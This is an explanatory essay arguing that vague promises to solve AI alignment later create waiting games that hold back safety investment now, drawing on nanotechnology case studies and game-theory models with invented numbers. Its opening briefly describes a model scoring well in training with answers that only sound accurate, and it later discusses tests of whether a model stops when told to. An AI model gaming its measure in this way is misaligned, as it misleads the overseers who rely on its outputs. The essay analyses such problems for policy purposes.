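# How vague promises to solve AI alignment later can hold back safety work now

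## What is a diffuse promise, and how can it lead to a waiting game?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult because companies train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on some measure, such as the approval of human raters. A model can score well without doing what people want. For example, raters may approve of answers that only sound accurate. People can catch and correct such errors as long as they can check the work. Once a system does things that its overseers cannot follow, they need some other reason to trust it, and researchers have not agreed on what that reason would be.

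Safety investment is the money, staff time, computing power or delay that goes into making a system safe or showing that it is. Delay counts because a company that holds back a finished model for another month of testing gives up a month of sales. How much investment is enough depends on the requirement, which is a testable statement of what a system or its developer must show before going further. For example, a company must show a regulator the results of trials before it sells a drug. People have yet to write many of the requirements for the alignment of very capable AI systems.

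Companies, governments and researchers often say that someone will solve alignment before it becomes critical. They may be right, but such statements can also change what people do now. Whether they do depends partly on how much they commit anyone to doing.

### Four things a promise can leave open

A diffuse promise leaves open at least one of these:

1. who will act;
2. what counts as done;
3. by when;
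4. what follows if they fail.

A concrete promise fixes all four, so that an outsider can tell whether the people who made it kept it.

A familiar promise of this type is "The field will solve alignment before AI becomes powerful enough for it to matter." The field is made up of people with different employers, and the sentence commits none of them to anything. It gives no test for whether alignment has been solved. It also gives no way to recognise when AI has become powerful enough for alignment to matter, so two reasonable people could disagree about whether that moment has already passed. It also doesn't specify what happens if the field fails.

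Here is a concrete version, with an invented company and invented numbers: "By 30 June 2028, an outside laboratory will test whether Company X's most capable model stops work when a user tells it to. The model must stop in at least 9,990 of 10,000 trials, including trials in which stopping means failing at its task. If the laboratory has not published a passing result by that date, X will train no more capable model until it does." On 1 July 2028 anyone can look up whether X kept its word. (The deadline need not be a calendar date. A trigger, meaning a measurable event, fixed in advance, that obliges a party to act, would do as well.)

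A concrete promise is not necessarily a good one. A model could pass this test and still mislead its users, ten failures in 10,000 may be far too many, and X could break its promise. But critics can dispute the specific terms and complain if the deadline passes unmet. Someone who does not yet know which test matters may also have an honest reason to be vague, and may do better to admit that uncertainty than to commit to the wrong test. The risk of choosing the wrong test is highest early on, when people know least.

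### Why a broad promise wins support and puts off investors

The idea that vague promises can hold back what they promise comes from studies of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Haico te Kulve, who studied the field at the University of Twente, wrote in *Anticipating Market Introduction of Nanotechnology-Enabled Drug Delivery Systems* (2014) that anyone who needs attention and money almost inevitably makes promises, but that overly broad promises may make large sponsors reluctant. He and his colleagues called the resulting impasse a waiting game.

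The same broad promise can attract a ministry and put off a firm. A ministry can fund "nanotechnology" for the sake of cleaner energy, better medicine and new jobs without choosing among them, and this breadth helps because more people find something to like. A firm has to pick a product, build a production line and find a buyer, but when the promise is broad, nobody has stated what customers will want or how much they will pay. The firm also can't recover money spent on the wrong production line, so it can gain by waiting until it knows more (economists call this gain option value).

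In a waiting game, parties who all want a result each hold back until another moves first. Robinson, Le Masson and Weil (2012), in *Waiting Games*, the editorial of a journal issue on the subject, stress that it arises from more than the parties' individual strategies, even where everyone accepts that the technology is promising and innovation necessary. Every party may be acting sensibly given what it expects of the others, so it is a mistake to look for one timid firm to blame.

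### Printed electronics: materials, presses and no customer

Organic and large-area electronics are circuits made with carbon-based materials that manufacturers can print onto plastic foil instead of etching into silicon. In the 2000s, promoters of the technology offered flexible screens, disposable medical sensors, printed radio tags for packaging, and solar cells cheap enough to build into roof tiles. Market analysts topped one another's forecasts, and one firm, IDTechEx, predicted a market of 48.2 billion dollars by 2017. The European Union funded research heavily, but hardly any products appeared.

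Each group along the supply chain had a reason to hold back. The chemical companies that made the materials were used to selling in bulk, and printing uses far less material than older methods, so its success threatened the way they earned money. Press makers waited for buyers. A manager at the German company Heidelberg said in 2009 that there was no point in developing equipment without a customer ready to buy it, and that his firm would rather wait until the technology and the market had matured. The firms that would have assembled finished devices waited for the materials and the presses. Hardly anyone knew who the final customers were. Michael Heckmeier, a director at Merck Chemicals, said the market had not taken off by the end of 2007 because of technical uncertainty and a lack of interested end users.

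Sealing shows the circle especially well. Organic materials decay when air and moisture reach them, so almost every product needed a better seal, and everyone in the industry knew it. Yet firms did only limited work on sealing, because a better seal would be profitable only if the field grew, which it could hardly do without one. Sealing is the closest parallel to alignment in this story, because every product depends on it and nobody buys it for its own sake.

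Game theory studies such cases mathematically. A game is a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A party's best response is the choice that gives it the best result, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every party is making a best response, so none would gain by changing its choice alone. A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, whether or not they paid for it, and one party's use leaves no less for the others.

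Suppose a seal costs 6 million euros to develop and is worth 4 million to each of two firms, which can both use it freely once it exists. If neither firm pays, both end up with zero. If one firm pays for the seal alone, it loses 2 million while the other gains 4 million. So if one firm waits, the other does best to wait too, and waiting on both sides is an equilibrium. Sharing the bill is also an equilibrium. If each firm pays 3 million, each ends up 1 million ahead, and neither would gain by pulling out, since half the money buys no seal. The two outcomes differ only in what each firm expects of the other. A firm has reason to put down 3 million euros if its rival signs a contract that names the sum, the seal and the date, but not if the rival only says, "We support the development of better seals."

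(Real firms could patent a seal and charge for it, which makes it less of a public good than in this arithmetic and gives someone a reason to go first.)

In late 2009, most of the industry people and researchers at workshops in Eindhoven and Heidelberg agreed that the waiting game described their own position. Three years later the overall situation was much the same, but not everyone had waited, and sealing for lighting, which had looked like the most stuck part of the work, was among the first areas to progress. The Holst Centre, a Dutch research institute, had announced a new sealing method, and companies including 3M and Corning had announced improved techniques of their own.

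### Drug carriers: who pays for the proof?

In drug delivery, it was easier to identify what was missing, because there was little clinical data to support the claim that nanotechnology reduced side effects. Nanotechnology here means enclosing a drug in a minute carrier, such as a liposome (a tiny bubble of fat). The hope is that the carrier releases the drug near the diseased tissue and spares the rest of the body. Despite the lack of data, more than two dozen such products had reached the market by the time te Kulve wrote, and forecasters expected sales to grow from 1 billion dollars in 2010 to 136 billion in 2021.

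University groups and small firms designed the carriers and depended on large pharmaceutical companies to fund and exploit them. The large companies waited for clinical proof. They had reason to want the technology to succeed, since they were running short of "blockbusters", the best-selling drugs they had built their business on.

Te Kulve interprets the impasse using a distinction from earlier work on technology assessment. Enactors develop and promote a technology. They think in terms of progress and obstacles, and they tend to assume that a good product will be adopted on its merits. Comparative selectors, such as drug regulators, patients, and health insurers deciding which drugs to reimburse, see the same technology as one option among several and ask what it costs and what could go wrong. The same organisation can be both. For example, a pharmaceutical company selects among carriers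 and then promotes the drug it has put inside one. Enactors make most of the promises, but selectors have the standards for judging whether those promises have been kept. Unless selectors say what they want to see, enactors don't know what they need to deliver.

In January 2010 te Kulve held a half-day workshop to bring the two sides together. No large pharmaceutical company came. He was told that nanotechnology was a low priority and that companies were wary of discussing their research. No clinicians came either, because some were too busy and others doubted that nanotechnology was worth their time. The attendees worked for research institutes, a supplier of delivery systems, a drug development firm, a microtechnology firm and a government body. Te Kulve took the absences as a sign of how hard coordination would be. Because of them, the workshop's account of what large companies were waiting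 for also came from people who wanted those companies' money.

By that account, the companies wanted results from Phase II trials, which test in patients whether a drug seems to work. The participant from the government body asked whether it really took clinical studies to persuade the companies. Several people said yes, and nobody disagreed.

The safety requirement was less clear. The government participant thought that regulators already had enough experience with liposomes to judge the new carriers. Someone who had dealt with regulators wondered whether the existing evaluations were good enough even for liposomes. The supplier of delivery systems regarded safety as his customers' concern rather than his firm's, but he asked about it anyway. He later told te Kulve that the answers had helped him judge his business forecasts, because doubts about safety could delay his customers' products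 and therefore his own sales.

The favoured way to break the impasse was an exemplar. Researchers would take one combination of drug, carrier and disease as far as clinical proof, and its success would persuade the rest of the industry. One participant wanted spin-off companies to form small supply chains to do this. Another wanted research programmes to fund links between the people who develop materials and the people who know the diseases. By the end, the participants were keen to try. The broad promise that "nanotechnology will transform medicine" is too vague to fail in public. An exemplar would supply much of the missing detail, because a trial of one drug for one disease can fail publicly.

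Proof might not have been enough. One participant pointed out that insurers might refuse to pay for an expensive therapy even if it worked, so patients would have to press for it. Another had tried to interest large companies in using carriers to rescue drugs with delivery problems. This participant reported that the approach worked in pre-clinical tests, but the companies did nothing with it because it was laborious and costly and did not fit the blockbuster model. Their inaction does not refute the plan, since the results were pre-clinical and not from Phase II, but it suggests that companies sometimes say they are waiting for proof when they are politely declining.

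### How far the nanotechnology evidence goes

Nanotechnology in food packaging fits the pattern. In *Emerging Technologies and Waiting Games* (2010), te Kulve describes reluctance to adopt it despite expectations of "wonderful benefits". His 2011 doctoral thesis, *Anticipatory Interventions and the Co-Evolution of Nanotechnology and Society*, reports that waiting games were "very visible" in both food packaging and drug delivery.

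But high hopes and deep uncertainty do not always lead to a waiting game. In *A game with rules in the making*, D'Silva, Robinson and Shelley-Egan (2012) argue that nanomedicine had avoided one "so far". They write that an impasse could have followed if legislators and regulators had kept to their traditional course of waiting and watching, but that opening up regulation and distributing it across several approaches prevented this. Their account is hard to reconcile with te Kulve's findings about drug carriers, which belong to the same field. Perhaps the two accounts describe different links in the chain, and rules moved forward while investment did not. If so, it makes more sense to ask who is waiting for whom, and for what, than to ask whether a whole industry is in a waiting game.

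Industries also differ in how they coordinate. In *Constructing Productive Engagement*, Te Kulve and Rip (2011) contrast food packaging, where firms and others consulted one another about nanotechnology only incidentally, with the semiconductor industry, which has a regular shared roadmap. *Why aren't they locked in waiting games?* takes the semiconductor industry as its case study.

These studies rest on interviews, documents and workshops. The workshops are limited as evidence because their materials may have influenced the participants' conclusions. A week before the drug delivery meeting, te Kulve sent the participants three scenarios, including one in which researchers try to overcome the impasse by demonstrating clinical value. The participants then settled on that approach. They may well have favored it already, but we can't tell from the meeting.

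From outside, a waiting game looks much like an immature technology, because in both cases firms hold back and products fail to appear. Silicon solar panels became unexpectedly cheap while developers of organic ones were still working on their seals. A firm that stayed out of organic solar cells for this reason had compared the two and preferred silicon, and was not waiting for anyone. To separate the two explanations, one would want a comparison with a similar technology that had equally immature products but a concrete promise behind it, and none of these studies has one. They show only that a promise can be popular with funders for years while the firms that would have to fulfil it hold back, and that many of the people involved can see this happening without being able to stop it.

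### From a stalled product to a stalled safeguard

In nanotechnology, the diffuse promise was about the product itself, and the product stalled. In AI, the promise is about a safeguard, alignment, which can stall while companies keep training and selling new models.

A press maker that held back from printed electronics earned nothing from them, which gave it some reason to look for a way to end the wait. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, can put off alignment work and keep earning money. Much of the harm from the delay would come later, and part of it would fall on people who never bought anything from the company. When everyone in an industry holds back, the problem stays roughly the same. But if developers postpone work on a safeguard while they keep building models, each new model adds to what the safeguard will have to handle.

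The comparison has limits. Nobody wants an assistant that ignores instructions, so developers have a commercial reason to align the models they sell, at least as far as customers can tell the difference. A waiting game shouldn't hold up that work. The work at risk is ensuring that a system more capable than its overseers still does what they intend, which no customer can check. Some of the results would also be public goods in the strict sense, because if one company publishes a method for aligning such systems, its competitors can use it the next day.

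Developers, governments and researchers could plausibly end up waiting for one another. Developers might wait for governments to state a requirement, governments for researchers to supply a test worth writing into law, and researchers for developers to give them money, computing power and access to models. Each group could say, with some justification, that another had to act first.

Some groups welcome a waiting game. When civil society groups called for a moratorium on nanoparticles and similar products until they were shown to be safe, they wanted the impasse that frustrated the promoters. A pause can also give people time to ask whether they want a technology at all. Supporters of a moratorium on AI might welcome a waiting game among developers for the same reason, but not one over alignment, because that would delay work on alignment while AI development continued on schedule.

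This suggests the hypothesis that diffuse promises to solve alignment later lead developers, governments and researchers to invest less in safety now than they otherwise would. For that to happen, people have to believe the promises enough to expect that somebody else, or their own later selves, will deal with the problem, and that expectation has to reduce what they spend today. Either condition could fail to hold. Evidence against the hypothesis would be safety investment that kept pace with the models' capabilities while the promises stayed vague, or companies that made concrete promises but invested no more than the others.

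A rival explanation is harder to rule out. Developers may underinvest in safety simply because they fear that competitors would overtake them, in which case the promise has no effect of its own. If so, filling in the four blanks would change little unless someone could also hold the developers to what they had written.

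## Why does each party wait when all would gain if one acted?

In the printed electronics example, neither firm would pay 6 million euros alone for a seal worth 4 million to it. If the seal cost only 1 million, either firm could pay the whole bill and still end up 3 million ahead. But a firm would end up 4 million ahead if its rival paid instead, and if both held out for that, neither would get a seal.

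The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 and named it the volunteer's dilemma. It is a one-shot game in which one person's costly act benefits everyone, and each would rather someone else did it. It fits AI safety if at least one developer could pay for the missing work alone and still gain. (If none could, they are back with the expensive seal and need a contract to share the bill.)

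### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose there are n players. If anyone acts, everyone receives a benefit b, and each player who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, everyone gets zero.

For each player, the game has an equilibrium in which that player acts and the others abstain. Any of these would suit the group, but the players are all alike, and the rules give no basis for expecting one over another. Theorists therefore usually study the equilibrium in which every player abstains with the same probability, q. This probability can represent each player's uncertainty about what the others will do, so the model doesn't require companies to choose at random.

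A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who abstains gets b unless all the others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Players will leave the matter to chance only if both choices are worth the same to them:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

It follows that q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and that nobody at all acts with probability q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

For the cheap seal, c/b is 0.25. With two firms, each abstains 25% of the time, and the chance that nobody pays is about 6%. With five firms, each abstains 71% of the time, and the chance that nobody pays rises to 18%. That chance approaches 25% as the number of firms grows.

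Each player is less likely to act in a larger group, as one would expect, but the group as a whole also fails more often, even though it has more potential volunteers. Under the condition above, a player is undecided between acting and waiting only if the chance that all the others abstain equals c/b, however many others there are. The group fails if that player abstains too, which in a large group almost always happens when the others have abstained. *Let George Do It* quotes the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued in 1965 that large groups supply shared goods less well than small ones.

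### What people do in the laboratory

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested these predictions on 648 people in linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each person decided once whether to volunteer. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received 10 euros. Each volunteer paid 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. The groups had 3, 15, 39 or about 100 members, and everyone knew their group's size.

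In groups of three, 31% of people volunteered when it cost 5 euros, almost exactly the predicted share, and 20% did when it cost 8 euros, about twice the predicted share. In the largest groups, the predicted share was below 1%, but around a fifth of people volunteered. All sixteen groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. The only groups without a volunteer were groups of three. Of these groups, 67% had a volunteer when it cost 5 euros and 41% did when it cost 8.

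In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had groups of 2 to 12 people play 20 rounds, which gave the players time to learn. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the formula predicts. But larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, which contradicts it. Their explanation is that people's choices contain some noise, and a large group needs only one person who acts for reasons other than the payoffs. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that other experiments also support the prediction about individuals but typically not the one about groups.

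So the claim that large groups fail more often is doubtful, at least when the stakes are a few euros. This is not much comfort for AI, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a serious delay could cost one of them a large part of what it hopes to gain. Of all the conditions in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, the three-person groups with the high cost come closest to that, and most of them failed. (Companies also have boards and shareholders to restrain the sort of impulsive generosity that rescued the large groups.)

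### The war of attrition

A company that holds back on safety today can change its mind next month, so a game with a single simultaneous choice doesn't describe its position well. The war of attrition models the choice over time. Delay hurts every player, and the first to give in does the work that benefits them all. Biologists first used the game to study conflict between animals, and *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) applied it to public goods. In that version, each player knows only its own cost of providing the good. Players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost eventually acts, but only after a delay.

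The arithmetic is simpler when all players have the same cost and know it. Suppose B is what the finished job is worth to each player, C is the cost of doing it, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a player marks down later benefits. At each moment, a player chooses whether to act now or wait a little longer.

- Acting now is worth B − C. Putting it off costs the player interest on that sum, r(B − C) a year.
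- If someone else acts in the meantime, the player saves C. If each of the other n − 1 players acts at a rate of λ a year, this saving is worth (n − 1)λC a year.

In the symmetric equilibrium the two amounts are equal, which gives:

λ = r(B − C) / ((n − 1)C)

In *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) derives a more general form of the same rule for two players, in which each gives in at a rate equal to the other's cost of waiting divided by the prize for outlasting the opponent. Here the prize is the avoided cost, C.

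If two firms each have B = 100, C = 50 and r = 0.1, each acts at a rate of 0.1 a year. Their combined rate is 0.2 a year, so the expected delay is 5 years. With five such firms, the expected delay is 8 years, and it approaches 10 as the number of firms grows.

Each firm can always act at once and get 50, and its expected payoff in this equilibrium is also 50. If one had acted immediately, the two would have received 150 in total (50 for the firm that acted and 100 for the other). Waiting gives them an expected total of 100, so the delay wipes out the whole gain from needing only one firm to act.

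Levin points out that, oddly, when the players in this equilibrium differ, the one with more to gain from outlasting the other gives in faster. With two firms, the one for which the work is more expensive would usually end up doing it. Levin suggests that this may be unrealistic, and shows that the oddity disappears if there is a small chance that either player will never give in. The player with less to gain from holding out then sometimes concedes immediately. Kambe's *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* extends this approach to larger groups choosing a volunteer.

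### When the best-placed player acts at once

Besides random waiting, the game has equilibria in which a particular player acts immediately because everyone expects it to. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, found that they could identify that player if the game had an end date.

Suppose a fix would bring each of two firms 10 a year, the need for it ends after 20 years, and the firms don't discount the future. Firm A can produce the fix for 30 and firm B for 50. A would still gain by acting until year 17, when three years of benefit remain, and B until year 15. After year 15, B will never act. A knows this and so has no reason to wait longer, which means A would act in year 15 if neither firm had acted before. Shortly before year 15, B can see that A is about to act, so B won't spend 50 to get the fix a few weeks sooner. A can see that B won't act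 then, so A does better to act a few weeks earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so A acts at the start.

Bilodeau and Slivinski prove that this holds no matter how distant the end date is, as long as acting has some fixed cost. Other things being equal, the volunteer is the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient one, or the one who will enjoy the benefit longest.

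All of this assumes that each party knows the others' costs and benefits. But developers do not publish what safety work would cost them in lost sales, and nobody knows when the need for alignment will end. A promise that "the field" will solve the problem makes matters worse because it leaves out who will act, which is the one fact that would end the wait.

People may also fail to follow such a long chain of reasoning. *Volunteering a Public Service*, a laboratory test of the prediction, found that subjects did not treat immediate volunteering as the obvious way to play. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, described by Kopányi-Peuker, groups of three had two minutes to find someone who would make an investment that benefited them all. About 84% of the groups succeeded, roughly two-thirds of them in the last moments. But in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon* (Otsubo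 and Rapoport, 2008), where payoffs shrank with delay, people in groups of nine volunteered earlier than theory predicts. An end date seems to make someone act, though not necessarily early. Morath (2011) calls the time limit an important tool for influencing how efficiently a group finds its volunteer.

### Adding a promise

The games above contain no promises. The extension below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

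Suppose the players come to believe that an outsider, say a university laboratory, may produce the fix and give it away. They expect it at a rate of m a year, so m = 0.05 means roughly a one in twenty chance each year and an average wait of 20 years. A player who holds back can now avoid the cost in two ways: another player may act, or the free fix may arrive. The cost of waiting is the same as before, so in equilibrium:

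r(B − C) = C × ((n − 1)λ + m)

λ = (r(B − C)/C − m) / (n − 1)

Players who hope for a free fix count on it in place of some of the effort they would otherwise have expected from one another. The table shows the results for the same two firms, with B = 100, C = 50 and r = 0.1.

| Rate at which the firms expect a free fix (m) | Rate at which each firm acts | Expected delay if the promise is empty | Expected delay if the promise is true |
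|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 6.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 25 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.10 | 0 | no end while belief lasts | 10 years |
| 0.20 | 0 | no end while belief lasts | 5 years |

At m = 0.05, an empty promise doubles the expected delay from 5 years to 10. The delay doubles for any number of firms because the promise halves the rate at which each one acts. At m = 0.1, no firm acts.

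A true promise also lengthens the delay, to 6.7 years at m = 0.05, even though the outsider's work adds to the firms' own. Each firm cuts its effort by m, so its rival gets no more help from others than before. Because both firms do this, their combined effort falls by twice what the outsider adds. A true promise shortens the delay only if the firms expect the promised fix in less than five years on average, which is how long they would have taken without it.

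At m = 0.05, a true promise leaves the firms no worse off. Each still expects 50, because the chance of getting the fix without paying for it makes up for the longer wait. People outside the game, who suffer from the missing safeguard but would not have paid for it, wait 20 months longer. An empty promise hurts the firms too if they believe it, since each then gets 37.5 on average instead of 50.

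### Why hope can outlast the evidence

The table assumes that belief stays constant, but people should lose confidence as years pass without a fix. Suppose the firms start out thinking the promise is equally likely to be genuine, with a fix arriving at a rate of 0.1 a year, or empty, with no fix ever arriving. The rate they expect is then m = 0.05, as before. After ten years with no fix, they should put the chance that the promise is genuine at 27%, and m falls to 0.027. As they lose confidence, the firms gradually resume work. If the promise is in fact empty, the expected delay is 7.7 years, worse than 5 but better than 10.

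Firms should lose confidence in a promise faster if it includes a milestone that is then missed. Suppose the promise includes a working prototype in year three, and nine in ten genuine promises would deliver one by then, but only one in ten empty promises would. If neither the fix nor the prototype has arrived by the end of that year, the firms' confidence should drop to about 8%. Without the milestone, three years without a fix would have left it at 43%.

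How quickly people lose hope in a promised solution depends on how much more likely another year without one would be if the promise were empty than if it were genuine. When the promise is to solve a problem "before it becomes critical", people would expect such a year in either case unless they agree that the critical moment has come, so they have little reason to change their minds. If there is no test of success, partial results can also pass for progress indefinitely. A distant fix gives people less reason to wait than a near one, so the most harmful promises are those whose fulfilment always seems a few years away.

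A concrete promise can also stop work. If both firms were certain of a free fix in exactly five years, waiting would be worth 61 to each today, against 50 for acting now. Both would wait, even though their combined payoff would be higher if one acted immediately (150, against 121). But the date limits the damage, because if the fix fails to appear, both firms know it on the same day and have no reason to keep hoping.

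### What the arithmetic leaves out

In these games, waiting only postpones a benefit, but a catastrophe could destroy it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. Waiting is now more dangerous, so each firm acts at a rate of 0.12 a year instead of 0.10. The disaster still comes before either firm acts about 8% of the time, and an empty promise with m = 0.05 raises this to 12.5%. The firms respond only to their own losses, so they act no faster if the disaster would also ruin people who have no part in the game.

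In these games, one act is also enough to solve the problem, and everyone recognises a solution when they see it. Alignment may instead need many partial contributions, some of which bring no benefit until others are in place. But developers interact repeatedly, so they can take turns, which players in a one-shot game cannot do. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* reports that pairs of players with equal costs mostly did so.

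A safer model can also attract customers or help its developer avoid lawsuits, which lowers the net cost of safety work, C. When C drops from 50 to 20, the expected delay falls from 5 years to 15 months. If the work is profitable on its own, no party has a reason to wait.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses how much safety investment such incentives produce in a market where one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might offer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the fines or lost reputation from such accidents, and the provider does not. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains over fees with each firm separately, after which the firms add their own safety training and compete for customers.

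The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer model lowers a firm's costs and helps it take sales from its rivals, so part of each firm's gain is another's loss. The provider, however, may invest too little, because its training benefits every firm but its fees capture only some of that benefit. The firms would then collectively be willing to pay it to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce this extra investment. This part of the market most resembles a waiting game over a shared safeguard.

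Tsoy's formulas also contain a version of the substitution in the promise example. As long as the firms do any safety training of their own, they offset extra training by the provider with an equal cut, measured by its effect on their models, and the final product is no safer. The total rises only once the provider has done so much that the firms have nothing left to cut. Here the firms respond to training that the provider has already done, and the total never falls. The total would fall if they cut back because of a promise that the provider then broke.

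Tsoy's results are theoretical and explicitly exclude catastrophic risks. They concern errors that become rarer with more training data, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and whose cost falls on the firms selling the product.

### Waiting on safety while racing on capability

AI developers are plainly racing to build more capable systems, not waiting for one another to do it. Their incentives differ from those in a waiting game because the first to finish a race wins the prize, while the first to act in a waiting game bears the burden for everyone. Economists have built several models of the AI race, including the one in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

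Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. A misaligned system would ruin both, whoever deployed it. Each player compares going first with letting the other go first, and the harm from ruin cancels out because it is the same in both cases. The players therefore race as though there were no danger, however great it is. This holds only if the rival would deploy anyway, with the same danger. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that mutual restraint can be stable before a race has begun if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the benefit of being first.

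In the waiting game, higher stakes shorten the delay. If the safeguard is worth 200 to each firm instead of 100, the expected delay falls from 5 years to 20 months. Convincing developers that the danger is serious could therefore lead them to do more safety work even if it didn't slow the race.

The two games can run at the same time in the same company. Barbieri and Konrad study a case where groups compete while the members of each group wait, hoping a colleague will act. More competition between the groups reduces the delay. This suggests that a race to be first with a safeguard would help, if there were a prize for it.

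A race for capability has the opposite effect, because it makes safety work more expensive. A month of extra testing matters little to a developer with no rivals but a great deal to one about to be overtaken. If the race raises C from 50 to 80 in the two-firm example, the expected delay rises from 5 years to 20 even without a promise. This supports the alternative explanation that developers underinvest because they fear their competitors. But the race also makes the firms more susceptible to promises. At C = 80, they stop work entirely when they expect a free fix in forty years on average, compared with ten years at C = 50.

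## Why does an unwritten requirement make waiting look sensible?

A developer considering alignment work often doesn't know what a fix would have to do. It may build a safeguard and then find that regulators or customers wanted a different one. This gives it a reason to wait even if it has no rivals and doesn't expect anyone else to pay for the work. In a war of attrition, by contrast, each firm knows what fix it wants and holds back in the hope that another will pay for it.

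### Building now or building to order

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 million euros, which it can't recover. The safeguard is worth 16 million euros to the developer if it meets the eventual requirement, and nothing otherwise. The developer estimates a 75% chance that the safeguard will meet the requirement.

- Building now is worth 0.75 × 16 − 10 = 2 million on average.
- If a government publishes the requirement in a year, the developer can build exactly what it asks for and gain 16 − 10 = 6 million. Discounted at 10%, that is worth 5.45 million today.

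The difference of 3.45 million is the option value.

The developer doesn't have to be sure that the requirement will appear. If the year passes without one, it can still build on the old terms, and a gain of 2 million a year from now is worth 1.82 million today. If p is the chance of publication within the year, waiting is better when:

5.45p + 1.82(1 − p) > 2

This holds for any p above 5%. The threshold is low because a fruitless wait costs the developer only 0.18 million in interest, while publication would bring it twenty times that.

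A year later the developer faces the same choice. If it always puts the chance that the requirement will be published within a year at 6%, it will keep waiting, and if that estimate is right, the wait will average almost 17 years. If it knew the publication date for certain, it would wait only if that date were no more than eleven years away.

These results depend on how sure the developer is that its safeguard will qualify and on who bears the cost of going without it, and governments could change both. If an official draft made the developer 95% sure that its safeguard would qualify, it would wait only if it saw at least a 65% chance of a final text within the year. Without such a draft, that threshold is 5%, but it would rise to about 33% if each year without the safeguard cost the developer 1 million in accidents and lost customers. If outsiders bore that cost instead, the threshold would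 stay at 5%.

The example's numbers are invented, but economists have long known that option value can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) studied irreversible projects whose costs and benefits both change unpredictably, and found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. In the example, the expected benefit of 12 million is only 1.2 times the cost of 10 million.

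None of this is a reason to put off work that would help meet almost any requirement, such as keeping good records of what a model does.

### Three parties waiting for one another

The example assumes that somebody is preparing the requirement. But a government may not be able to write a good one for very capable AI systems until someone has built and tested a safeguard. In that case, the developer is waiting for information that nobody is producing.

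The following game, again with invented numbers, has three players. Developers can build trial safeguards and give outsiders access to their models. Researchers can devise tests and try them on those models. Governments can turn the tests into a requirement. Each player either moves, at a cost of 2, or waits. If all three move, they get a workable requirement worth 5 to each. If any player waits, those who moved lose the 2 they spent.

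| What the other two players do | Payoff from moving | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Both move | 3 | 0 |
| One moves | −2 | 0 |
| Neither moves | −2 | 0 |

If everyone waits, a player that moved alone would lose 2, so waiting is an equilibrium. If everyone moves, a player that dropped out would give up 3, so moving is an equilibrium too. (The game also has an equilibrium in which the players choose at random.)

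In the volunteer's dilemma, players wait because they hope to benefit from someone else's work. Here, a player that waits gets nothing from the others' work, and it waits because it doubts that they will move. It should move only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that both of the others will. If it thinks each has an independent 60% chance of moving, the chance that both will is only 36%, so it should wait.

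Talk can help in this game because no player gains by misleading the others. If a research institute says, "We will publish a test by June if you give us access by January," a developer has good reason to believe it. Vague promises help less. If each of the three parties promises to act only after another has, all three could be sincere and keep their word even if no one ever acts.

The game exaggerates the problem by making each move all or nothing. A rough safeguard can lead to a rough test and then to a provisional rule, and developers can do some of the testing themselves. Governments can also write rules before researchers agree, as they have begun to do for AI, and correct them later.

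### Waiting to see what others do

A developer can also learn from its competitors. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models firms that each may or may not have an opportunity to invest. The more firms have one, the better the prospects for all of them, but a firm can tell that another had an opportunity only if the other invests. No firm's profit depends on what the others do, yet firms still delay, because they can learn about their own prospects by counting how many others invest.

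The figures from the safeguard example illustrate this with two developers. Suppose an approach to alignment is equally likely to work or not. If it works, each developer has a 75% chance of finding a promising design. If it doesn't, the chance is 25%. A developer that has found one therefore thinks there is a 75% chance that the approach works, and building is worth 2 million, as before. If it then sees its rival build, its confidence rises to 90% and building is worth 4.4 million.

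If the rival were certain to build whenever it had a design, waiting a year to watch it would be worth 2.5 million, so the developer would wait. The developer would build if the rival were certain to hold back, because it would learn nothing by waiting. In equilibrium, a developer with a design has an 80% chance of building immediately, which makes waiting worth exactly 2 million, the same as building immediately.

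Each developer thus expects 2 million, the same as if it couldn't see its rival. In the model generally, delay "dissipates all of the gains from learning", as lecture notes from Ohio State University, *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, put it. If neither developer builds in the first year, each takes the other's inaction as bad news and lowers its confidence to 60%. Each needs 62.5% to break even, so neither ever builds, even if both have a design that works.

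More firms would not help much. Chamley and Gale find that once there are many firms, another one only increases the number that delay. Investment stays low for a while and then either surges or collapses. According to the Ohio State University notes, when firms are numerous and patient, they almost never make a bad investment but may fail to make a good one.

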